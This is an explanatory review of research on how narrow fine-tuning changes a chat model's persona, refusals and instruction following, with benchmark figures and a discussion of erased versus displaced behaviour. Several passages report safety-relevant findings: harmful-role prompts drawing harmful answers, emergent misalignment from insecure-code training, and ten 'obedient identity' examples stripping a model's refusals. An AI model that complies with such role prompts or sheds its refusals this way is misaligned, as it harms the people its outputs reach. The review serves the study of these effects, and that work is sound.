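# What narrow fine-tuning leaves of a chat model's persona and instruction following

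## What are a chat model's persona and instruction following, and what does fine-tuning change?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to answer users as a helpful assistant. ChatGPT and Claude run on chat models, and companies such as Alibaba and Meta publish chat models that anyone can download and modify. Developers often take one of these models and train it further for a single job, such as labelling harmful content, marking answers, scoring which of two replies people would prefer, or describing what goes on inside another model. This is called narrow fine-tuning. A model that serves another system without talking to end users is called an auxiliary model. Narrow fine-tuning usually teaches the model its job, but it can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change, such as whether the model still follows a requested format or declines a dangerous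 request.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

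Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Lambert divides it into three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example answers and teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people rate higher and mostly affects style. Reinforcement learning trains the model on problems with checkable solutions.

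All of these stages rely on a chat template, a fixed layout that turns a conversation into one string of tokens. The template gives each message a role: system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), user or assistant. It puts special markers around each message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes until it produces an end marker. Some templates also include a brief description of the model's persona. For example, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reproduced in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), opens with a system message that names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant.

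Much of the assistant's behaviour depends on this layout. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as though it were a field in a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. Some of the assistant's behaviour persists without the layout, however. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject.

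### What supervised fine-tuning constrains

Most narrow fine-tuning is SFT. For a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of the example answer, after the prompt and the answer so far. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum; one at probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. As Lambert notes, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the prompt, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions.

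Every term in that sum belongs to one prefix, meaning a prompt plus the part of the answer already written. At that prefix, training raises the score of the example's token and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Behaviour on prefixes outside the data can still change, because the same weights produce every output, but the loss has no terms for those prefixes and so doesn't measure whether the change is for better or worse. For example, a model that has perfectly learned ten thousand one-word verdicts gets the same loss whether or not it can still write a letter.

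Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) make the same point in *InstructReplay* about penalties that keep a model close to its original. Such a penalty directly affects only the prefixes where the developer applies it, and affects other contexts only through the shared weights. They illustrate the resulting gap with SmolLM3-3B, a small chat model that they trained on short factual answers and then asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. The original model had written 155 words in lowercase, but the fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital.

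Developers do not always update all the weights. LoRA, a common method that takes fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few parameters. Together these additions form an adapter, and removing it restores the original chat model exactly. With the adapter on, the model's behavior on prompts outside the training data can still change, because LoRA uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't measure responses to those prompts. In six comparisons by Shi and colleagues, scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA and 28.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The models also learned much less with LoRA, as accuracy on the new facts rose by 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

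### Four things to keep apart

"The assistant" is shorthand for several behaviours, and a model can lose one and keep another.

| Behaviour | Meaning | A sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Doing what the prompt asks, including limits on format, length and content that were not in the training examples | The model answers in its trained format when the prompt asks for a different one |
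| Helpfulness | Giving an answer that serves the user's purpose | Replies are accurate but too thin to use |
| Refusals | Declining the requests that the developer wants declined | The model complies with harmful requests, or turns down harmless ones |
| Default character | The self-description, tone and values that appear when no prompt asks for a role | The model gives itself a human biography, or turns hostile |

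The assistant persona, in the broad sense, is the character a chat model shows by default, including its refusals. Refusals have their own row because a model can stay polite and assistant-like while complying with every request.

Fine-tuning can change safety behaviour very differently from one category of harm to another. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows this by comparing misalignment scores before and after fine-tuning for 121 models derived from Qwen3-14B and 92 derived from Gemma3-12B-it. On copyright, both families became safer on average. In many categories the spread between individual models was larger than the average shift, so a family's average is a poor guide to how any one model changed.

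### The persona as a direction inside the model

A persona is visible in what a model writes, but researchers have also looked for it in the activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed map so far, using the open chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

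They listed 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan. For each role, they wrote five system prompts with the help of another model and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and used the same questions without any role to get a vector for the default assistant.

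The team then ran principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 spanning all the roles, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one end of this direction, but well inside the range on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis directly, as the average default-assistant activation minus the average of the role vectors. This axis points in roughly the same direction as the first one found by the analysis.

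To test whether the axis affects behaviour or merely correlates with it, they used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt the role named in the prompt. When Qwen was prompted as an economist and asked where it came from, its normal answer that Alibaba had developed it changed to a claim that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models harder to misuse through prompts that assign a harmful role. Without steering, they gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of such prompts. Steering cut that rate substantially, mostly because the models addressed the topic harmlessly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, which is one more reason to count refusals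 separately from character.

A gentler version of the intervention, activation capping, acts only when the activations fall below a set point on the axis. On Qwen and Llama it removed nearly 60% of the harmful responses (Anthropic's summary says roughly half) with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. So an intervention can shift character, at least along this direction, without weakening instruction following. Narrow fine-tuning may not separate the two as well, because it changes the weights and does not target a single direction.

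The axis is a partial measure of the persona. On ordinary chat responses, all the persona components together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations; the rest probably reflects content and syntax. None of the three models was a frontier system or used reasoning training, and Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight line captures the whole assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the assistant's direction in high-resource languages has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the English one (1 would mean the same direction), but only 0.71 in low-resource languages. Checking the persona only in English may therefore miss changes in other languages.

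### Persona selection as a hypothesis

The axis for this character seems to exist before post-training, when it is already associated with helpful kinds of people. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of two models and used it to steer the matching base models, which have had no assistant training. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered base models wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often about religious purposes.

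Marks and colleagues build a general account on findings like this one. In pretraining, a model has to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, and so it learns to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. *The persona selection model*, as they call the account, treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. An idealised version would read

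$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona}).$$

Training a model on an answer gives more weight to characters who would have answered that way. If this is right, the effect of narrow fine-tuning on the model's character depends on what the examples imply about the speaker. Almost any competent speaker could give a bare "unsafe" label, so training on such labels should change the character little. Code with unexplained security holes implies a careless or malicious speaker, which would help explain emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

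It remains a hypothesis, and its proponents present it as incomplete. They do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chat model does, that it is one consistent character, or that post-training teaches nothing new. They also think the strict Bayesian reading goes somewhat too far. In one of their tests, the text had a user flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and the model completed the user's words. A pure predictor of text has no obvious reason to favour either outcome, but the model gave the preferred one 88% of the time and the other 1%. The base model behind it usually split about evenly.

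A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong objected that much of the evidence could have supported the account whichever way it came out. If training on insecure code had left models well-behaved, a supporter could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely untrained. The reply was that the code in question looks egregious, and that for other results it is harder to argue that the opposite outcome would also have fit the account. In one such result, a model that learned archaic bird names went on to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The critic conceded that the bird case was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

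Later work comes closer to testing this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for persona directions, for traits such as evil or sycophancy, at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished chat model, as the account would predict. Post-training weakened the directions at different stages. SFT reduced the effect of the impolite direction, while the evil and sycophantic directions weakened only with preference training. The results of *Story Imprinting* (2026) are harder to reconcile with the account, because assistants picked up traits from third-person stories about human characters, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

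### Three ways to make an auxiliary model

How much of the original can survive depends first on what the developer does with the model's output.

The most drastic change is to make the model output a score instead of text. A standard reward model, which rates responses in order to train other models, passes the activation vector at the last token of a prompt and response through a small new layer that returns one number. Lambert describes this as the default design. The earlier layers keep most of what they learned, though training usually adjusts them too. The model no longer writes anything, so it can't show a tone, describe itself or refuse in words. Instruction following can survive only as a score that changes when the instructions in the input change. Some safety classifiers work in a similar way. The Stream version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes it, has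 two such layers that return a safety label and a harm category after each token.

Other developers keep the text output and train the model to write fixed labels. For example, Alibaba's team made the Generative version of Qwen3Guard by applying SFT to the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Each prompt sets out the task, a safety policy, the harm categories, the dialogue to judge and the required format, and the model writes its verdict in that format. The model keeps all the chat model's components and can still write any sentence. But the loss covers only short verdicts after one kind of prompt, so it does not penalize changes to the model's other behavior. Changing the policy in the prompt may or may not change the verdict, and the model may answer an ordinary question as an assistant or just write another label.

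A third kind of fine-tuning keeps free-text output but changes the input. To build a model that describes another model's internal states, a developer can insert the other model's activations at placeholder positions in the prompt, where word vectors would normally go, and train the model being built to answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. The model has to learn to interpret activations, which chat users never send. It still writes text, and if the questions vary, it also practices part of instruction following, because the right answer depends on the question. It doesn't practice refusing unless the developer adds examples of refusals.

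## How much instruction following is lost after narrow training?

After training on short answers about biomedical research, the small chat model SmolLM3-3B passed 9% of the prompts on a standard test of instruction following, down from 71%. This was the worst of six cases that Shi and colleagues measured for *InstructReplay*. Models of similar size fine-tuned by other researchers have lost only a point or two on the same test, so the size of the loss depends heavily on what the model was trained on and how.

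Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of three to four billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct) separately on each of two sets of 9,600 question-answer pairs. One set came from documents about energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. Training updated all the weights and went through each set once. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

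### What IFEval tests

The test of instruction following was IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a particular closing phrase, an answer in JSON, or no commas. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) lists its four scores. Prompt-level scores count a prompt as passed only if the response meets every instruction in it, while instruction-level scores count each instruction separately. Both have a strict version, which checks the response as written, and a loose version, which allows extras such as an introductory line.

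Shi and colleagues report the strict prompt-level score on the first 120 prompts of the test, which has 541 in total according to *Forgetting* (2025). With 120 prompts, each one is worth about 0.8 points, so differences of a few points mean little. The six drops they measured were much larger, between 33 and 62 points.

When asked for a lowercase letter about voting, the fine-tuned model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election," and the IFEval program failed the response because of the capital P. The same sentence without the capital would have passed, even though it is too short to be much of a letter. IFEval therefore measures compliance with checkable constraints, and a model can pass with an answer too thin to be helpful.

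### The damage in three small models

The team compared every fine-tuned model with its original on five benchmarks. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Benchmark | Task | Mean change | Range | Median words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 → 20 |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 → 42 |
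| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve varied reasoning tasks | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Write short programs | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 → 23 |
| MMLU | Choose among options in 57 academic subjects | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | No written answer |

The losses varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen3 lost only five or six points on mathematics, while SmolLM3 lost 35 and 45. SmolLM3 solved about half of the 64 programming problems before the biomedical training and none after it. Phi-4-mini's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 74% to 4%.

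Shi and colleagues combine the five results into a forgetting score. If $G_k^0$ is the original model's score on benchmark $k$ and $G_k$ the fine-tuned model's, then

$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k).$$

Putting the five mean changes into this formula gives

$$\frac{44.9 + 28.0 + 36.0 + 30.5 + 0.4}{5} = 27.96.$$

The paper gives 28.07. The small gap arises because the team applied the $\max$, which sets any gain to zero, to each fine-tuned model before averaging. Qwen3 gained 1.05 points on MMLU after one training set and 2.81 after the other. Those gains offset part of the other models' losses in the mean change of −0.4 but count as zero in the forgetting score, so MMLU contributes an average loss of 1.05 points instead of 0.41. Divided by five, the difference adds about 0.13 to the total, which explains the gap apart from rounding.

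### Why MMLU hardly moved

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and this study scored it from the models' probabilities rather than from written answers. The prompt contained five solved examples, the new question and the start of a reply. The scorer took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability at the next position. A model could therefore get the point even if it would have written something else when answering freely. This method can detect lost knowledge, but not a reply that is too short, in the wrong format or missing a required part.

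BIG-Bench Hard, where the models did write their answers, shows how much those faults can matter. Over the six cases, the share of replies from which the scorer could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. Correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571 out of 1,620, but readable wrong answers also fell, from 370 to 328. So the models didn't simply start giving more wrong answers in the expected format. (Whether they could still have solved those problems is a separate question, which these scores can't settle.)

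Many checks for forgetting rely mainly on multiple choice, so they can miss a loss of instruction following. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses five tests of earlier abilities. Four are multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, and only IFEval requires written responses. If the other four scores stayed level, a 45-point fall on IFEval would lower the average by only nine points. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports that a modified form of fine-tuning on mathematics moved a general average only from 56.1% to 55.9%, but that average covers MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA, none of which tests whether a model follows format or length instructions. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) uses all 14,042 MMLU questions to check a model trained on industrial reports. A steady score on that many questions would be good evidence that the model kept its general knowledge,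 but weak evidence that it still follows instructions as well.

Narrow fine-tuning can also lower MMLU scores, sometimes by more than IFEval scores, so neither test can substitute for the other. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about 200 invented authors. Llama-3-8B lost 21.7 points on IFEval and 3.6 on MMLU, the same pattern that Shi and colleagues found. Qwen3-4B lost more on MMLU (19.6 points) than on IFEval (9.4 points).

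### More than a matter of length

Although the models' answers became much shorter, instructions about length were among the least affected, so missed word counts probably weren't the main reason the models failed IFEval. Still, across 60 models that Shi and colleagues trained with ten different methods, those that kept closer to their original answer length also tended to keep more of their IFEval score (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical orderings).

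| Type of instruction | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words, sentences or paragraphs | 59% | 48% |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 90% | 35% |
| Required opening or closing phrase | 90% | 13% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 100% | 24% |
| Combinations, such as giving two answers | 73% | 10% |
| Keywords | 82% | 51% |
| Letter case | 84% | 64% |
| Punctuation | 91% | 81% |

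Compliance with length instructions fell by 11 points, while compliance with the four types that require structure or specific content fell by 55 to 77. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that answers everything in one sentence. A one-sentence answer can easily avoid commas and stay under a word limit, but it can't include three titled sections or a postscript.

Even so, brevity probably doesn't explain all of the failures. Shi and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to prompts that the original model had passed. The fine-tuned model failed 79% of the time when its response was less than a quarter as long as the original's. It still failed 43% of the time when the two responses were similar in length, though that group had only 28 responses.

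### Larger surveys

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found much milder losses. It compared models before and after training on 12 public benchmarks, across almost 30 combinations of model and training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models.

Their count is stricter than a comparison of averages in one respect. When a model gets ten new questions right and ten old ones wrong, its average stays the same, but Harmon and colleagues count the ten losses. They then subtract the losses that lucky guessing would produce. For questions with $k$ options and average accuracies $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$, that correction is

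$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}).$$

With four options and accuracy of 70% before training and 60% after, the correction is 0.1 × 0.4, or four percentage points. Even after this correction, their measure showed more forgetting in a Qwen2.5 coding model than the simple change in accuracy did, so the counting rule probably doesn't explain why their results look milder.

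A likelier reason is the choice of models and benchmarks. Many of the models came from developers who trained on broad mixtures of data or on only a small amount. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and did not include IFEval. But the models had to write out their reasoning and finish with a line in a set format, so failing to follow that instruction could lower their scores.

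OpenCodeReasoner models, which NVIDIA trained narrowly on reasoning about code, showed consistently high forgetting, while OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, showed low to moderate forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that some code models gave a number when the prompt asked for an option's letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. They attribute much of the measured forgetting to weakened instruction following, and note that the result depends on how the scorer extracts answers.

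*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared eight popular mathematics models and eight coding models from Hugging Face with their parent models. Average scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 71.3% to 52.7% for mathematics and from 75.0% to 45.1% for coding. The mathematics models had been trained on written-out reasoning, so models can lose instruction following even when their training answers are not short. When a problem also came with formatting rules, these models solved more of the mathematics than their parents (65.0% against 40.6%) but met the harder measure of formatting less than half as often (21.3% against 50.1%).

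The same team also trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. This task is closer to an auxiliary model's work because the output is a fixed set of numbers. When the researchers gave the models IFEval prompts, which had nothing to do with food, the parent models identified 98.8% as irrelevant, but the fine-tuned models identified only 22.6%. One fine-tuned model assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!". When given meals in other languages and told to reply in the language of the query, the fine-tuned models did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for their parents.

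### Cases with small losses

Narrow training can do less damage than this. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 19,000 correct mathematics answers written by a much larger Qwen3 model. IFEval scores fell from 81.0% to 79.5% for Qwen3-4B, from 74.4% to 69.8% for GLM4-9B and from 78.3% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The training may have changed the models' original behaviour so little because a capable chat model wrote the answers. Other abilities declined more, with GLM4-9B losing 12.9 points on MMLU.

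*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an IFEval score of 82.5% before training and between 80.5% and 83.8% after training on each of three tasks. The training signal came from the model itself.

The loss also depends on the settings of ordinary fine-tuning, such as the learning rate. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports two runs that reached nearly the same mathematics scores. One reduced the loose IFEval score from 73.9% to 54.4%, and the other, with a lower learning rate, reduced it only to 68.9%. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the Llama-3.1-8B experiment in which *Retaining by Doing* (2025) had reported its strongest forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. With gentler settings, the model learned the new task better than in the original setup, and its average score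 on earlier abilities hardly fell.

Shi and colleagues used one fixed learning rate for standard fine-tuning and did not search for a setting that would preserve general behaviour. Their average drop of 28 points therefore reflects one plausible training setup, and a more careful one might have produced a smaller drop.

### What carries over to larger models

The table shows how IFEval scores changed after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The studies did not all use the same prompts or version of the score, so only the large differences are informative.

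| Starting model | Training examples | IFEval change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Short biomedical answers | −61.7 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Short biomedical answers | −33.3 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Answers about invented authors | −9.4 | Prashant and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics answers from a larger model | −1.5 | Diao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Answers about invented authors | −21.7 | Prashant and colleagues |
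| GLM4-9B | Mathematics answers from a larger model | −4.6 | Diao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics answers from a larger model | −4.1 | Diao and colleagues |
| Parents of eight mathematics models | Mathematical reasoning | −18.6 on average | Tang and colleagues |
| Parents of eight coding models | Coding | −29.9 on average | Tang and colleagues |

Three of the results are for versions of Qwen3-4B, which lost 33, 9 and 1.5 points. These models are the same size, so the spread must come from the training examples, the training settings and how each team measured the loss. Larger models don't always lose less, since the 32-billion-parameter model that Diao and colleagues trained lost more than their 4-billion-parameter one. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less, but mainly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter coding model that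 Tang and colleagues tested lost 73.4 points on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports IFEval losses of 10 to 24 points for a model of the same size, but that model started as a base model, not a chat model.

These results don't justify expecting a 45-point loss in a larger model, or assuming that a larger model is safe. The kind of damage seems more likely to carry over than the amount. Both the fact-trained models and the nutrition models gave answers in the form they were trained on, even when the prompt called for something else. Many auxiliary models learn from labels or scores even shorter than the answers Shi and colleagues used, so the losses Shi and colleagues found are a more relevant warning for such models than the mild losses after training on full mathematics solutions. Evidence for large models is limited,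 because the biggest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

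## Is the lost behaviour erased or only displaced?

After biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B passed only 9% of IFEval prompts. Fine-tuning may have erased its ability to follow those instructions by overwriting the weights that made it possible. Or it may have only displaced the behaviour, meaning those weights still work but the model has learned to do something else, in this case answer in one sentence. The difference matters because a better prompt or a few extra examples might bring displaced behaviour back. Experiments so far mostly favour displacement for the sudden losses early in fine-tuning, but the newest ones also find a slower loss that looks like erasure.

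### What would tell the two apart

A benchmark score can't show whether the behaviour was erased or only displaced, because either would cause the same drop. Harmon and colleagues warn that their own measure of forgetting may count as forgotten some knowledge that the model still has but the prompt no longer brings out. Researchers therefore try to recover the lost behaviour.

Changing the prompt is the cleanest test because it leaves the weights unchanged, so any behaviour that a new wording restores was still in the model. Recovery after retraining on a few examples is weaker evidence, because the examples may teach the behaviour afresh. This evidence is stronger when the examples are far fewer than the model first needed, or when the model is tested on facts that the examples don't contain. Editing the weights without new data avoids that problem, but an edit that copies from the original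 model may put the behaviour back instead of uncovering it. A failed attempt is always weaker evidence than a successful one, because some other prompt or edit might have worked.

### The task-inference account

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave the displacement view a formula in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They treat a model as a mixture over the tasks that a prompt might be asking for:

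$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the weight the model gives to task $t$ given prompt $x$, and $p(y \mid x, t)$ is the probability of answer $y$ if the task is $t$. On this account, fine-tuning mainly shifts $p(t \mid x)$ towards the task in the training data. Harmon and colleagues summarise the result as a skew in which task the model infers, with its capabilities left in place.

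Suppose a developer trains a chat model to label posts as "safe" or "unsafe", then asks it to explain in two sentences why a post might upset readers. Answering as an assistant now competes with writing a label. Only an assistant's answer can be a good explanation, so the chance of getting one is the weight on answering as an assistant times the chance that such an answer is good. The numbers below are invented.

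| Case | Weight on assistant task | Success at that task | Chance of a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| After, ability displaced | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| After, ability erased | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Displaced, with a reworded prompt | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Erased, with a reworded prompt | 0.70 | 0.042 | 0.03 |

A model whose behaviour was erased and one whose behaviour was only displaced score the same on the original prompt and differ only when the prompt changes. Kotha and colleagues tested for this difference by moving the prompt away from the fine-tuning data while still asking for the same thing, and found that lost capabilities could return. Translating a request into another language is one way to change the prompt like this.

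Although a successful recovery supports the account, a failed one is hard to use as evidence against it. Nobody observes $p(t \mid x)$ directly, so a defender can always say that the new prompt was still too close to the training data.

### The output format comes first

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, observed this kind of displacement in mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters and no chat training. They fine-tuned it to say whether one sentence follows from another, using training data in which the only answers were "True" and "False". After 300 steps, the model also answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt contained a solved trivia example. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

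To find out when the model learned this habit, the team shuffled the training labels, so that the model could still learn the format from the data but not the task. They then compared the gradient (the direction in which a training step changes the weights) on the shuffled and the real data. At the start the two gradients had a cosine similarity near 1, so the model learned little except the format in the first steps. After 400 steps the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. By then the model answered nearly every trivia question with "True" or "False".

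Wang and colleagues called this format specialisation and designed a training method, ProMoT, to reduce it. The method first trains only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which captures most of the format. It then trains the model's own weights with that prompt attached. The user removes the prompt for other tasks. When given a report on a motor race to summarise, the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote "True", while the ProMoT model wrote that Lewis Hamilton had won the Italian Grand Prix. The original model had named the wrong race. Much of the format can therefore be stored in a removable prompt. This suggests that the habit can be prevented to some extent during training, but it doesn't show whether it can be undone afterwards.

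Format and ability can't always be separated. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple linear classifier that learning a teacher's preferred wording can cause wrong answers on an old task, even when every training example is correct. If a teacher always writes "yes" for yes but alternates between "no" and "nope" for no, training concentrates the positive answers on one word and splits the negative ones between two. The model picks the highest-scoring word, so "yes" can win on an old question whose answer is no.

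In their notation the model answers yes when

$$\langle \Delta\alpha, x\rangle + \xi_\beta(x) > 0,$$

where the first term carries the meaning and the second comes only from preferences among words that mean the same. A large enough second term reverses the answer while the first still points the right way. The proof needs specific conditions, including a teacher with stronger wording preferences for one answer than for the other, and its support comes from simulations, not language models. Still, it shows why a wrong answer, as opposed to a right answer in an odd format, is not proof of erasure.

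### Instruction vectors

In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the displaced ability in a chat model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six tasks in turn, including meeting summaries, Python code and science questions, then tested it on other material in two forms. In the plain form, the model had to continue a text such as "The capital city of Japan is", while in the instruction form it had to pick the right answer from numbered options. Across four general benchmarks, accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form and rose by 1.93 in the plain form. The team scored both forms by likelihood, so a difference in scoring method can't explain the gap.

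To build an instruction vector for each task, they then gave the model prompts with several solved examples and averaged the activations of each attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, restored one head's average at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The instruction vector is the sum of the averages from the ten heads with the largest effect. In a demonstration on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, adding the vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that was doing well cut accuracy from 52% to zero.

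The vectors had changed little after fine-tuning, even where performance had dropped, and Jiang and colleagues report that adding them back restored performance. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns on top of old skills. This fits well with the task-inference account, in which the vector represents the task and the rest of the network can still do it. The result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model could still work out the task without the added vector.

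Adding solved examples to the prompt normally helps a model recognise a task, but in this attempt to recover the ability it lowered accuracy by a further 14.67 points. Harmon and colleagues had a better result with Qwen coding models, which tended to answer ordinary questions and then add code; solved examples made them do this less. The first result could still fit displacement if the examples made the prompt look more like the fine-tuning data, which is a plausible but post hoc explanation.

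The 2024 study used a single model. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) extended the approach to several models and sequences of tasks. It also turned the approach into a training penalty that keeps a model's ordinary outputs close to those it gives with the vector added.

### Recovery after a little retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) coined the term spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* for cases where a model's score falls although it still has the underlying knowledge. In their first example, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes over ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals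 written by the original model, and the score went back to about 99%.

Ten examples seem far too few to rebuild what safety training had taught with an estimated 100,000 or more. But the score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well. The result shows that refusing came back easily, but it is weaker evidence that the original judgement of what to refuse also returned.

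A second experiment rules out relearning more convincingly. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the old knowledge survived, they retrained copies of the model from various points in this training on half of the old questions, then tested them on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining set. Accuracy on the test half was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the copy from the end of training on the new people.

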